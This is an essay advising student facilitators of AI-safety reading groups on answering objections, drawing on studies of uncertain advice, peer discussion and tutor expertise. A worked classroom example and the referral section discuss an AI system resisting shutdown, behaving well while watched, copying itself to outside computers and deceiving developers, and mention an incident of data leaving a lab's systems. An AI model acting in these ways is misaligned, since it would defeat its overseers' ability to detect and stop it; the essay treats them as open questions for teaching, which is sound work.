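*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 participants received advice about uncertain events such as baseball games. Participants rated advisers who began a prediction with "I am not sure" less favourably than advisers who made the same prediction without it. But participants didn't object to uncertainty in the prediction itself. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020), they rated advice such as "a 57 percent chance" of a win at least as highly as a flat prediction that the team would win. However, they disliked "probably"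 when it came from an adviser who otherwise seemed confident.

*Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) later measured whether people act on uncertain advice. In 12 studies, 17,615 people made forecasts and then saw an adviser's. In most studies, they chose which forecast to submit for a possible bonus. Some saw only the adviser's best guess, for example that two football teams would score 45 points in total. Others also saw a range, such as a 75% chance of between 30 and 60 points. In all but one study, people who saw the range were more likely to follow the adviser, though the difference was not always statistically significant.

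Vague admissions of uncertainty lower trust more than precise ones. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) gave 1,122 people a short text containing an estimate, such as the number of unemployed people in the UK. Some texts also included a numerical range, and others included a statement that the estimate was somewhat uncertain and could be higher or lower. Average trust in the number was 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague statement. Only the vague statement made a statistically significant difference.

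Participants also rated their trust in the people who wrote the report. The vague statement lowered the average from 4.55 to 4.19, a much smaller fall, and a second experiment found no significant fall. This is fairly reassuring for a facilitator because it suggests that people doubt the claim much more than the person making it.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same in 12 countries. They told 10,519 people that about 17% of those aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% slightly lowered trust in the figure but not in its source. Saying only that the figure was uncertain could lower trust in both. In a second study, with 2,309 people in the UK, ranges also had very little effect on trust when the figures were forecasts of deaths. The result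 for forecasts matters for AI risk because many of the disputed claims are about the future.

A facilitator should not respond to these results by inventing a range. The sports ranges came from past data or betting odds, and the COVID-19 range came from published research. A facilitator who says that the chance of catastrophe is between 5% and 40%, without evidence for either number, makes a guess sound like a measurement. Facilitators can usually be specific in words instead, by saying which part they understand, which part they don't, and which way they lean.

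The experiments also didn't test a simple "I don't know", which is the reply facilitators most need to know about. The advisers and reports always gave an estimate. Research on humility is slightly more relevant. *The relationship between trust and humility*, a systematic review, found that people mostly trust others more when they show humility, but the results are inconsistent, including those for intellectual humility.

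If newcomers overestimate how much organisers know, as Hawking thinks they do, then a facilitator who admits ignorance about reinforcement learning corrects that mistake, and some loss of credibility would be appropriate. The loss would be a problem only if participants also stopped believing the facilitator about things the facilitator does know.

Bluffing is riskier. In experiments by Sah and colleagues (2013), people read hypothetical eyewitness testimony, and an error badly damaged a confident witness's credibility but did much less damage to a witness who had been less sure. If a facilitator confidently makes up an explanation of how a training method works, a PhD student in the group may notice before the meeting ends.

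### "I don't know" and "nobody knows"

A facilitator who says "I don't know" leaves open whether someone else has the answer. Saying "nobody knows" is a claim about the whole field, so a facilitator needs some knowledge of the field to say it honestly.

A facilitator may not know what the penalty term does in reinforcement learning from human feedback, but it would be false to say "nobody knows." That answer is roughly right when a student asks whether AI will spread slowly, like electricity. Saying only "I don't know" would also be true, but it may suggest that the answer is in a reading the facilitator skipped.

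*Dealing with Uncertain Situations*, a theoretical discussion of how people respond to uncertainty, suggests why facilitators might confuse "I don't know" with "nobody knows". Not knowing something may be most unpleasant when the facts exist and only the person lacks them, and less embarrassing when nobody has established them. This is a hypothesis about the person who doesn't know, not a finding about listeners. If it is right, an embarrassed facilitator will be tempted to say "nobody knows" even when a textbook has the answer.

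A facilitator often can't tell which admission is true, and the honest reply is then to say so. This adds one sentence and tells the participant what the facilitator will find out.

### What guides recommend

Facilitation guides agree that a leader need not know everything, but they differ on what should happen next. *Running Program Sessions* suggests saying "I've made a note that we're confused about this", then proposing to move on and do some research between sessions. The word "we" spares the participant from being the only one confused. It could also mislead, since a participant with a clear objection may not be confused, and might prefer to hear that the facilitator has no answer.

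Cancer Clear and Simple's *Strategies for Responding to Difficult Questions* was written for people who lead health education sessions without medical training, a position much like a student facilitator's. The leader listens to the whole question, repeats it aloud and decides whether it is relevant to the topic. Irrelevant questions go into a "Parking Lot", a list for later, and relevant ones get a response. A leader who doesn't know the answer can tell the group that they are not a medical expert and then do one of several things:

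- refer the participant to a good source, such as the National Cancer Institute, and ask them to report back at the next session;
- write the question down, look it up and report back themselves;
- ask the lead facilitator in their area.

After the last session, the leader takes the participant's contact details so that they can still send an answer.

The parking lot is only for off-topic questions. McCurdy's guide has a similar tip for tangents, to "put a pin in this" and come back after the discussion. Neither method suits an objection to the week's main claim. In the session on power-seeking, the objection that models don't want anything is directly relevant, so a facilitator who parks it is using an otherwise respectable technique to deflect it.

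A curious participant may enjoy being asked to do the research, but a sceptical one may feel that the group makes claims and leaves its critics to check them. The facilitator could offer to share the work.

Another option is to name a person to ask. A commenter on Hawking's essay suggested telling the participant that the question deserves a more confident answer than the facilitator can give, and recommending someone to message. This works well if that person has agreed to take questions. Otherwise the participant may write to a stranger and hear nothing.

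*Running Program Sessions* also encourages facilitators to make clear whose view they are presenting. They may be explaining a basic course idea, reporting what some people believe, playing devil's advocate or giving their own opinion. Keeping these apart helps facilitators avoid the appeal to clever people. A facilitator who says "Some researchers argue that a capable system would resist being switched off, though I'm not sure I follow the argument" tells participants something useful without asking them to accept the claim on anyone's authority.

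The guide also warns facilitators that critics consider a first-week talk too favourable to deworming programmes, and suggests that they read about the controversy in case someone brings it up. An alignment group could add similar warnings to its syllabus, starting with any reading that assumes trained models want reward.

### Wording for each kind of objection

The replies below combine these recommendations with the kinds of objection already described. They are illustrations, and nobody has tested them.

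| Objection | Possible reply |
|---|---|
| A technical question with a known answer: what does the penalty term do? | "I don't know, but it's a standard method, so there will be a definite answer. I'll look it up and send it to everyone before next week." |
| An objection that defeats one version of an argument: training with reward doesn't make a model want reward. | "I think you're right, and the argument I just gave fails at that step. There may be a version that doesn't need it, but I can't give you one now." |
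| A dispute among informed people: AI will change things slowly, like electricity. | "People who have studied this disagree. Some think organisations will take decades to adapt. Others think AI could speed up AI research before that matters. I lean towards the second view, but I can't show you that the first is wrong." |
| An objection that events may have overtaken: models misbehave only in contrived tests. | "That was a fair summary last year. I know there was an incident in July, but I don't remember the details well enough to say whether it answers you." |
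| An objection to acting on the argument: students can't do anything about it. | "That could be true even if everything we've discussed is right. I haven't got a good answer, and I don't want to repeat the case for the risk as if it were one." |
| An objection the facilitator can't place. | "I can't tell whether there's a standard answer that I haven't learned or whether this is an open problem. I'll try to find out which." |

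Each reply takes less than half a minute. Most start with something the facilitator knows, because a bare "I'm not sure" appears to be the most damaging way to admit uncertainty. The second reply concedes the point outright. Facilitators may find this the hardest because it feels like losing, but a participant who sees a facilitator drop a bad argument has some reason to take the remaining ones seriously.

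A facilitator who promises to send something has to send it. For the dispute about slow adoption, the facilitator can only send a good statement of each side.

### When to move on

*Running Program Sessions* advises facilitators to keep track of whether the discussion is useful for most of the group, and to change the subject if it isn't. That is sensible but incomplete, because an objection can bore most of the group and still undermine everything planned for the next hour.

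Moving on is usually right once the participant has agreed that the facilitator understands the objection, the facilitator has said what they can't answer, and nobody has anything to add. More talk at that point tends to produce guesses. Moving on is also right when another week actually covers the objection, or when one participant has had a long turn and others are waiting.

The facilitator shouldn't move on as though the participant had conceded. If the next topic depends on the disputed claim, the facilitator can treat the claim as an assumption: "Let's assume for now that developers do give an AI system the wrong goals, and ask whether it would seek power. Maya doesn't accept that assumption, and if she's right, a catastrophe couldn't happen this way."

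Maya can discuss power-seeking on these terms without granting that the goals will be wrong. But good arguments for the later premises don't remove her doubt about the earlier one, so the facilitator should mention that doubt again when the group reaches the conclusion. The organisers in the story from Hawking's essay left out this step.

*Running Program Sessions* suggests using the last few minutes to ask each participant for something they learned, something that still confuses them or some feedback. Someone whose objection was passed over can then raise it without interrupting anyone, and the facilitator has another chance to address it. The facilitator also learns which replies failed, which may prevent some sceptical participants from leaving without saying why.

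### Practising the reply

It is hard to say "I can't answer that" gracefully for the first time in front of eight people. The role-play in McCurdy's training for effective altruism facilitators offers one way to rehearse. It took up half of the main session. At first, each round had five minutes of mock discussion and three of feedback in the small group. Some facilitators found the feedback too short, so McCurdy changed the split to four minutes each, and the complaint stopped. Ten of the 70 people who suggested improvements wanted more role-play, though its popularity doesn't show that it improved their skills.

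An optional session dealt with objections. Facilitators voted for the five misconceptions and criticisms they had heard most often. In small groups, one person raised a criticism and the others responded, using a shared document of suggested replies. Of the 20 people who named the most valuable part, nine chose the discussions and eight chose the document. Two people wanted more guidance on playing devil's advocate, which suggests that raising a convincing objection takes practice too.

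Rehearsing answers to common criticisms should leave facilitators stuck less often, but it gives them less practice at responding when they are. An alignment group could change the exercise so that the person playing the participant picks an objection from outside the document, preferably one they believe. The facilitator gets four minutes to restate it, say which part they can't answer and propose what to do next. An observer writes down the objection as they first heard it, so that during feedback the group can check whether the facilitator replied to that objection or to an easier one.

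## Having the group work on the objection

A facilitator who has admitted to having no answer can ask the group to look for one. Whether this is worth the time depends on the objection. Five people who don't know what the penalty term does won't find out by talking, but they may be able to work out whether a conclusion follows from its premises, even if none of them could have done it alone.

### Discussion among people who don't know

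The best-known evidence comes from an undergraduate genetics course at the University of Colorado Boulder. Smith, Wood and colleagues wanted to know whether students learn from discussing a question or just copy a neighbour who seems to know. Their study, published in *Science* in 2009, used 16 pairs of multiple-choice questions. The two questions in a pair tested the same concept with different details. Students answered the first question alone, discussed it in small groups and answered it again. They then answered the second question alone, and the instructor explained nothing in between. Bruff's *Article* (2009), a commentary on the study, gives these results:

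| Share of students who were right | First question, alone | First question, after discussion | Second question, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 pairs | 52% | 68% | 73% |
| Difficult pairs | 16% | 32% | 54% |

Copying could explain the rise from 52% to 68%, but not why 73% correctly answered a new question they had not discussed. Inside Higher Ed reports that even among students who got the first question wrong both times, 44% got the second one right. Guessing among four options would give 25%.

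Smith and colleagues also concluded that discussion helps when nobody in the group starts with the right answer, which is the result that matters most to a stuck facilitator. They inferred this from the percentages. Suppose, for illustration, that students formed groups of three at random. On a difficult question, the chance that all three were wrong at first is 0.84³, or about 59%, so only 41% of groups had anyone to copy. If everyone in those groups learned the concept and nobody else did, about 41% of students would understand the second question, but 54% answered it correctly. Lucky guesses could account for much of the gap, though 41% is a high estimate, since only 32% were right straight after the discussion.

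The study had no control group. Smith and colleagues acknowledged that students may benefit just from seeing two questions in a row on one topic. Bruff suggests testing this with a comparison group of students who spend the same time thinking alone.

An expert's answer is still useful after a group discussion. A follow-up study, *Combining Peer Discussion with Instructor Explanation Increases Student Learning* (Smith, Wood and colleagues, 2011), found that discussion followed by an explanation worked substantially better than either alone. A facilitator who hands an objection to the group should still try to bring back an answer.

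### Why a dispute about AI risk is different

In *Why does peer instruction benefit student learning?*, Tullis and Goldstone (2020) studied 208 students in six psychology classes who answered questions, rated their confidence, talked to a neighbour and answered again. Accuracy rose from 65% to 72%. When partners disagreed, 42% of the students who had been wrong switched to the right answer, while only 21% of those who had been right switched to a wrong one.

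Confidence had some influence, but if students had simply followed the more confident partner, accuracy would have reached only 69%. Tullis and Goldstone think that explaining an answer aloud tests whether it makes sense, and that right answers tend to do better on this test.

Group discussion should work best when one student can show another why an answer is right, as in logic or mathematics. Tullis and Goldstone caution that on simple questions of fact or perception, discussion may strengthen a wrong answer if most people start with it. Scheffer, in *A Summary and Commentary on Smith et al.'s "Why peer discussion improves"*, notes that the genetics study used only conceptual questions.

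Participants can't prove to each other during the meeting whether AI will spread slowly. If four of five think the objection is weak before the discussion and all five do afterward, the group may have learned something, or the majority may have worn down the fifth. Unlike the genetics students, whose instructor knew the answer, the alignment group has nobody who can check its conclusion.

Most objections have a part that a group can check. For example, five beginners can make real progress on "Do the limits on adoption also apply to research inside an AI company?" because it is a question about how an argument works. They don't have the evidence to answer "How much will AI speed up AI research?" The facilitator can give the group the first question and save the second for somebody who knows the research.

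### What a facilitator's expertise adds

Universities have studied non-expert discussion leaders for decades in problem-based learning, where small groups of students discuss a problem, read about it separately, then meet again to explain it. A tutor guides them but is not supposed to lecture. Some universities hire older students as tutors because staff are expensive, and researchers have compared student tutors with staff tutors.

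*Facilitating small-group learning* (Moust and Schmidt, 1995) describes two experiments in law courses at the University of Limburg in the Netherlands. Moust randomly assigned 230 first-year students to groups led by staff or by student tutors, and later did the same with 160 more. Exam results did not differ between staff-led and student-led groups in either experiment. However, some of the staff tutors were not lawyers, and when Moust removed non-experts from the staff group, expertise did make a difference. He did this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the experiments, but it suggests that being on staff was a poor measure of expertise.

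Moust and Schmidt also had students in two courses rate their tutors from 1 to 5. Student tutors scored higher than staff on understanding students' difficulties and explaining things at their level, which the researchers call cognitive congruence. They averaged 3.7 against 3.4 for staff in one course and 3.6 against 3.3 in the other. One student recalled that other tutors took a while to see what the problem was, while a student tutor could usually name it in a word. Students also found staff more authoritarian, especially in the second course. They knew which tutors were staff, so their expectations may have affected the ratings.

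A student facilitator may therefore be good at working out what a participant means. But cognitive congruence depends partly on subject knowledge. In Moust's analysis, it came from using expertise appropriately and taking a personal interest in students, and it was associated with better discussions, more private study and higher achievement. Getting on well with the group can make up for some missing knowledge, but a facilitator can't explain reinforcement learning to beginners without understanding it.

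Two larger studies from the same university help explain when a tutor's expertise matters. In *Influence of tutors' subject-matter expertise on student effort and achievement*, Schmidt, van der Arend and colleagues (1993) compared expert and non-expert tutors across 336 staff-led groups in health sciences. Students with expert tutors did somewhat better and studied longer, and the effect on achievement was strongest in the first year. In *Resolving inconsistencies in tutor expertise research*, Schmidt (1994) analysed data from 1,800 students and found that expertise mattered mainly when a unit was poorly structured or students lacked prior knowledge. He suggests that students in those conditions turn to the tutor for direction.

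Later reviews are less favourable to experts. Leary, Walker and colleagues (2013), in *Exploring the Relationships Between Tutor Background, Tutor Training, and Student Learning*, combined 94 studies that compared problem-based learning with lectures, and found that its advantage was about the same whether the tutors were experts or novices. They cite a 2002 review by Dolmans and colleagues among the works that put facilitation skill ahead of expertise. But Leary and colleagues counted anyone with one more degree than the students as an expert, and they mostly compared experts in some studies with novices in others.

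Mlika, Zorgati and Mezni (2022), in *The Impact of Tutor Expertise on the Students' Scores in Active Learning*, even found an advantage for non-experts. That result deserves little weight, because their "experts" included subject specialists, tutors with good facilitation skills and, in one study, lenient markers.

A trained non-expert is probably enough when the readings are well organised and participants know enough to use them. An introductory fellowship usually meets the first condition, but many participants are new to the subject. An unexpected objection can also fall outside the readings, where Schmidt's results suggest that expertise matters most. Exams in law and health sciences have marking schemes, so none of these studies tested how well a non-expert leads a discussion of an unsettled question.

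### A 15-minute procedure

The following procedure suits an objection that several participants share, or one whose answer the next topic depends on. It takes 15 minutes of a 90-minute meeting. Nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure, though research on peer discussion supports some of its steps.

| Minutes | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | The facilitator writes the objection where everyone can see it, and the person who raised it corrects the wording. |
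| 2–3 | Everyone privately rates, from 0 to 10, how far the objection lowers their confidence in the claim it disputes. |
| 3–6 | Participants form random pairs and build the strongest version of the objection. |
| 6–9 | The same pairs build the strongest reply to that version. |
| 9–12 | Each pair presents its reply and points out the weakest step. |
| 12–13 | Everyone privately rates the objection again. |
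| 13–15 | The facilitator reads out both sets of ratings without names, and the group writes down what is still open. |

The pairs are random because people tend to sit near those who think as they do. Tullis and Goldstone found that neighbours gave the same answer more often than chance would predict, and suggested random pairing to produce more disagreement. If the number of participants is odd, one group has three people.

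Everyone works on both sides, so the person who raised the objection doesn't have to defend it against the whole room. The pairs also have to give reasons, which ASCB's teaching guide *Instructional Interactions* associates with better discussions.

Fifteen minutes is a short time for a group discussion. A guide on BlueDot Impact's blog, by a facilitator of its biosecurity course, recommends using visible timers and explaining a rule on speaking time in the first session. When someone has talked for a minute or two, the facilitator raises a hand, and the speaker has about 30 seconds to finish. If the speaker carries on, the facilitator summarises the point and calls on somebody else.

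Suppose a participant named Tom objects that if an AI system became dangerous, people would notice and switch it off. His objection denies the premise about failure of control. The facilitator writes the objection down, and Tom changes "people" to "the company running it".

The five participants split into a pair and a trio to make the objection stronger. They argue that large models need expensive hardware in data centres, and the company can cut the power. A system that isn't running can't carry out even a clever plan, so the harm is limited to whatever it can do before someone notices.

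The pair replies that noticing is the hard part, because a system that behaves well while people are watching gives them no reason to switch it off. They say their weakest step is assuming that a system could keep this up for months, because they don't know whether it could. The trio replies that a system could copy itself to other computers. When the facilitator asks how they know, they admit they are guessing.

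The ratings might look like this:

| | Tom | Ana | Wei | Sara | Leo | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 8 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 5.2 |
| After | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 4.6 |

The names are only there to make the changes easier to follow. Tom and Ana now think the objection is weaker, while Sara and Leo, who had more or less dismissed it, take it more seriously. The average hardly moves because these changes are in opposite directions. The changes don't show whether Tom is right.

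The group writes down two open questions. How long could a model hide dangerous behaviour from the company running it? Could a current model copy itself to a computer that the company doesn't control? These are narrower than Tom's objection, and the facilitator can look for evidence on both. The UK AISI incident is relevant to the first, although it supports both sides. Staff did detect a problem, but the sign they noticed was data already leaving their systems.

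The procedure is a poor use of time when the objection is a technical question with a known answer, or when only one participant cares about it and the rest of the session doesn't depend on it.

### A critique that became the session

Some objections need much more than 15 minutes. The AISafety.com Reading Group, which meets online every Thursday and is not a student group, set aside a whole evening for one. Usually the host summarizes a text for half an hour and the group then discusses it. For *AISafety.com Reading Group session 328*, the text was the fourth chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would wipe out humanity. Someone named Petr had written a substantial critique of the chapter. The announcement linked to the critique and said the group would discuss it point by point after a joint presentation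 by Petr and the host.

The host wrote that the two of them had worked hard to understand each other, though they still disagreed. Understanding each other without having to agree is a realistic aim when experts dispute the objection. A critic who helps present the disagreement can correct a weak version of the objection before anyone replies to it, and a written critique gives everyone else time to think.

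The announcement came before the meeting, so it is evidence that a group can organise such a session but not that anyone learned from it. The format also needs a critic willing to write and a host with time to prepare. A fellowship could try a smaller version, in which the participant writes a page during the week and presents it with the facilitator for ten minutes at the next meeting. The facilitator should make this optional, since raising a fair objection doesn't commit a participant to extra work.

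### How group work goes wrong

Discussion can make a group more confident in an answer even when the answer is wrong. In Tullis and Goldstone's classes, when two partners had chosen the same answer, their confidence rose by about one point out of ten after they talked. This happened whether the answer was right or wrong, though confidence rose somewhat more when it was right. Two participants who both assume that a model can copy itself may leave the meeting more sure of it without having learned anything.

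BlueDot's guide advises facilitators to write their own answers to the exercises before a session, so they can compare participants' answers with them. Facilitators can't do this for an objection they didn't expect, but they can ask whether the speaker read, worked out or guessed each factual claim, and write the source beside it. The guesses then go on the list of open questions, however good they sounded.

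Participants may also hide their doubts and go along with the group. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, subjects judged which of three lines matched another in length after several actors had given the same wrong answer. The subjects repeated that answer about a third of the time, although the right one was obvious. They conformed much less often when one actor gave the right answer. The right answer to an objection about AI risk isn't obvious, so the majority's influence could well be stronger.

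Private ratings are a partial remedy. The facilitator shouldn't reveal the first ratings before the discussion, because ASCB's guide reports that showing a class its votes at that point may push students towards the most common answer. The facilitator should also give their own view last, if at all. In a group of five, people can often guess who wrote which number, so an anonymous online form works better than slips of paper.

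A group whose members already agree is harder to guard against. After discussion, a like-minded group tends to hold a more extreme version of the view it started with, which psychologists call group polarisation. Myers and Bishop found in 1970 that discussion among high school students made the less prejudiced groups even less prejudiced and the more prejudiced groups even more so. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie had people from a liberal city and a conservative city in Colorado discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in separate groups. The liberal groups generally became more liberal and the conservative groups more conservative, even in what people wrote privately afterwards. Private ratings therefore don't prevent polarisation, because people have actually changed their minds.

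This can happen even if everyone reasons sensibly. Suppose five participants all know the same argument for an objection, and each also knows two replies to it that the others don't. Each starts with two reasons against the objection and one for it. After they share everything, each has ten against and still only one for. The objection now looks much weaker to them only because of who was in the room.

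People who sign up for a course on AI risk are probably more worried about it than most students, so an alignment group is likely to know more replies than objections. Having every pair build the strongest version of the objection helps a little, but the pairs can only use arguments they know or can invent. It is better to also have the group read an argument from outside, such as two pages by someone who holds the objection, before the second rating.

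The facilitator can also watch the ratings for a shift further in the direction the group already leaned, such as five people starting at 3, 3, 2, 4 and 3 and finishing at 1, 1, 1, 2 and 1. They may have found an excellent reply, in which case somebody should be able to write it in two sentences, with a source for any fact it depends on. If nobody can, the facilitator should leave the objection on the list.

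## Sending participants to readings, reference sites and AI models

When a discussion leaves a question open, a facilitator's quickest response is to send a link, but this can go badly. In 2022, a data scientist who helped run Finland's effective altruism group described her experience of being sent readings. She had a degree in machine learning and five years' experience in the field, and she wanted to understand why several friends in the group took AI risk seriously. When she disagreed with one of them, the friend would send a text that was supposed to make the point better. She would read it and still disagree, sometimes less convinced than before. If she had already read it, the friend might drop the argument and tell her that people can have different views. She would rather have heard why the friend thought the text answered her objection.

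This is one person's experience, mostly with friends rather than facilitators. By then she had started hiding her real opinions in these conversations, so her friends may not have known which objections to answer. The AI systems of the time were also far weaker, and some of her technical doubts no longer apply, but her complaint about links doesn't depend on how capable AI is.

### Why links fail

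The text often answers a different question from the one the participant raised. Tom, the participant who argued that a company would notice a dangerous AI system and switch it off, might receive a link to *Why can't we just turn the AI off* on AISafety.info, a reference site about AI risk started by Rob Miles, who makes videos on the subject. The page mainly explains that an AI system with a goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, just as a parent who didn't care about their own life would still resist being killed because a dead parent can't protect a child. Tom doubts that the system could succeed, not that it might try, and the page addresses his doubt only in a footnote, which says the system might copy itself or hide its intentions.

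The same page also fails to help a participant who thinks that a predictor doesn't want anything, but for a different reason. Its argument assumes that the system has goals, which this participant disputes, so the argument will look circular to them.

A text can also be out of date. In one of the *All AGI safety questions welcome (especially basic ones)* threads, where beginners ask questions on an online forum, a commenter wrote that, as far as they knew, no AI system could carry out plans over days or weeks in the real world. A participant who is sent that comment today will be reading about systems several generations old, and may not realize it.

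The hardest failure to spot is when people send a text that isn't what persuaded them. The Finnish data scientist asked her friends what they had read before they became convinced. Most often, they answered that they had started reading because they already thought the subject important, so the links they sent her hadn't changed their minds. On an introductory course, she also found three people with a background in machine learning who had been deeply influenced by *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book. The same book had made her take AI risk less seriously, partly because of a passage about AI systems built by aliens elsewhere in the multiverse.

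Sometimes a participant's objection to a reading is right, and sending her back to reread it won't help. One participant complained that her course's curriculum described an AI system as deceiving its developers when, in her view, the people checking its work had just judged that work badly. The course's designer agreed that the wording was ambiguous and replaced it. The new version explained that deliberate deception was probably beyond the systems of the time, although some had learned behaviour that misled people.

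### What a useful referral contains

A referral has a better chance if it includes four things:

1. The exact passage. Many participants don't finish the set readings, so a whole article is a lot to ask.
2. The premise it bears on, so that the participant can see before reading whether it addresses their objection.
3. Why the facilitator finds it convincing, or which part they don't find convincing.
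4. A date to discuss it.

The third is the hardest. A facilitator who can't write that sentence may not have understood the text, or may believe the claim for some other reason, and it is better to find this out before sending the link. The date matters because a link sent without a date tends to end the conversation.

Nobody seems to have tested this list, but it agrees with the rules of the *AGI Safety FAQ / all-dumb-questions-allowed thread*, which opened in June 2022 for people who were too embarrassed or intimidated to ask basic questions elsewhere. The rules rank a short answer with a link to a longer one highest, followed by a direct answer, a bare link, and no reply.

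Here is a bad referral for Tom:

> AISafety.info has a page on why we can't just turn it off. Have a look!

And here is a better one:

> Tom, you said the company would notice a dangerous system and switch it off. Could you read the third paragraph of AISafety.info's page on off switches, and the footnote on ways to avoid shutdown? They take about two minutes to read. The paragraph, which is about power-seeking, gives a reason why a system would resist. I find it convincing because it applies to almost any goal, even a harmless one, but it doesn't address whether the company would notice. The footnote mentions hiding intentions and making copies but gives no evidence that a system could do either, so I'll look for some. Can we talk for ten minutes on Thursday, starting with where you think the argument goes wrong?

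In the second message, the facilitator admits that the page doesn't answer most of Tom's objection. Tom may still disagree on Thursday, but he will know why he was sent the link. A message like this takes perhaps ten minutes to write, and a volunteer can't spend that long on every question. For a technical question with a known answer, a link to a clear derivation is usually enough.

Facilitators can make specific referrals only if they know what the person doubts. In *AI Safety* (2024), a blogger recounts a call with two people who asked which steps of the argument he found plausible. He thought, for example, that an AI system could improve itself by talking to people, but that the speed of human conversation would hold it back. At the end of the call, they recommended a video channel and the front pages of two websites. The recommendations may have been good, but the callers had learned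 enough to send him something on the speed of self-improvement.

### Reference sites and question threads

AISafety.info is the obvious place to look up a common objection. Volunteers and a group of five to ten editors wrote and revised its answers, according to *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI*, the site's funding appeal from about 2023. *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch*, also from AISafety.info, reported 280 answers online and hundreds more in draft, and asked specialists to suggest improvements in their own areas. The answers are summaries by people who know the literature, and most are short enough to read in a meeting.

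It is less certain how well the AISafety.info team can keep the site's answers current. *Keep Stampy Alive*, a funding appeal named after the site's chatbot, described the team as a skeleton crew spending $6,000 a month, half the usual amount. By May 2026 the appeal had raised $395 of the $40,000 it sought. The site was still growing that year. The Alignment Research Feed, which collects new writing on alignment, lists an answer about representation theorems from 26 February. But a theorem in decision theory doesn't go out of date, while an answer about what AI agents have done might have needed revision after the summer's incidents. Before sending an answer of that kind, a facilitator should check whether it mentions recent systems.

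AISafety.info also takes a side. Its *Intro to AI safety* sets out to build a case for existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or something comparably bad. *What is this site about?* says the editors aim to reflect the views of AI safety researchers, including all the major positions where those researchers disagree. That policy is reasonable, but it covers debates within the field better than objections from outside it. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, are mostly arguing from outside. The notes to *Experts are highly concerned* do acknowledge some outsiders, citing Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, two prominent researchers who reject the worry about extinction.

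The site handles strong objections unevenly. In the last footnote of the off-switch page, the editors concede that some current language models could arguably count as "corrigible", meaning that they cooperate with people's attempts to correct them. The editors reply that the hard part is making a powerful system with goals corrigible, which is a fair distinction. A sceptic might think the concession is the most important sentence on the page, but a participant who reads only the main text will miss both it and the reply. The site also leaves out people who deliberately use AI to do harm, so it is the wrong place to send someone asking about bioterrorism.

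In its 2023 appeal, the team acknowledged the larger risk that the project could do harm by spreading views that are common in the field but turn out to be wrong.

Question threads are messier because anyone can answer and nobody is responsible for correcting old replies. The 2022 thread also asked people to rephrase objections as questions, so that "these concerns are fearmongering because of X" became "but what about X?" This keeps the discussion polite and makes it easier for nervous people to speak, but it treats someone who has an argument as if they only lacked information.

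A thread can show disagreement that a finished answer would hide. In the first exchange of the 2022 thread, someone asked why people assume that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a person across most tasks, would be a utility maximiser. A utility maximiser always acts to get as much as possible of some single measure of value, and the questioner pointed out that humans are intelligent but don't fit that description very well. One person replied that a system would achieve more of its goals by turning itself into a maximiser. Another asked why people and organisations don't do the same, then. A third claimed that every machine learning system built so far is a utility maximiser, because training minimises a mathematical function. Someone answered that this describes the training and may not describe the trained model, which is close to the distinction Turner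 drew in his essay on reward.

A beginner who read only the third reply would pick up the mistake that Turner warned about. The full exchange also includes a correction, but nothing on the page marks which reply is correct. A facilitator can send the question with the two replies that disagree and ask the participant to judge between them.

Questions also change as they move between sites. A volunteer added this one to AISafety.info but changed "AGI" to "superintelligence", because progress in language models suggested that a weaker AGI might well not be a maximiser. The volunteer thereby conceded part of the objection, and a participant who starts from the finished answer may never learn that. The organisers of the later *All AGI safety questions welcome (especially basic ones)* threads planned to add more questions and answers to the site in the same way.

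### Where to find the other side

A participant with a serious objection should be able to read someone who holds it. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lays out the argument for existential risk and lists the gaps she sees in it. The argument's first step is that superhuman AI systems are likely to be goal-directed, and she gives three reasons to expect this, including the commercial value of systems that pursue goals. For someone who thinks that predictors don't want anything, her essay is a much better referral than the off-switch page because it presents goal-directedness as a claim that needs defending. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* prints selected counterarguments under each argument, which suits a group with ten minutes to spare.

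*ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) is a good choice for a participant who finds the idea of a rogue AI system implausible. Nielsen reviews arguments from both sides and suggests that many people dismiss the danger because they reject that one scenario. He thinks the basic problem is the power that superhuman AI would confer, including the ability to make dangerous technologies more easily, whoever or whatever is in control.

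Other texts collect objections mainly to answer them. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) assesses arguments that critics have made in the popular media. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (July 2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio replies to sceptics and argues that uncertainty about extreme risks calls for precaution. His essay predates the most recent versions of the objections. *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* is based on interviews with 22 sceptics in the effective altruism movement. It is mainly useful for showing a facilitator what people who have thought about the question still doubt.

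Campaign groups also publish rebuttals, but these need more care. PauseAI's *Rebutting Skeptical Arguments About AI Existential Risks* gives each objection a line or two. It answers the claim that advanced AI is far away by saying that progress has been fast, that powerful systems are inevitable at some point and that safety research takes time anyway. That may satisfy someone who thinks AI progress is slow, but it doesn't address Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which is mostly about adoption. For conversations with people who say AI risk sounds like science fiction, ControlAI's *Handling Common Reactions* suggests acknowledging the concern, showing what current systems can do and mentioning technologies that people once thought impossible. This is advice on managing a reaction, and a facilitator who follows it without asking which part sounds like science fiction could easily answer the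 wrong objection.

### What AI models are good for

AI models can now answer most of the technical questions a beginner raises, and they will keep explaining as long as the participant keeps asking. A facilitator who doesn't know what the penalty term does in reinforcement learning from human feedback can get a correct derivation in under a minute, and can easily check it against the worked example with an honest answer and a flattering one. If the model gets different numbers from the same starting values, there is a mistake somewhere.

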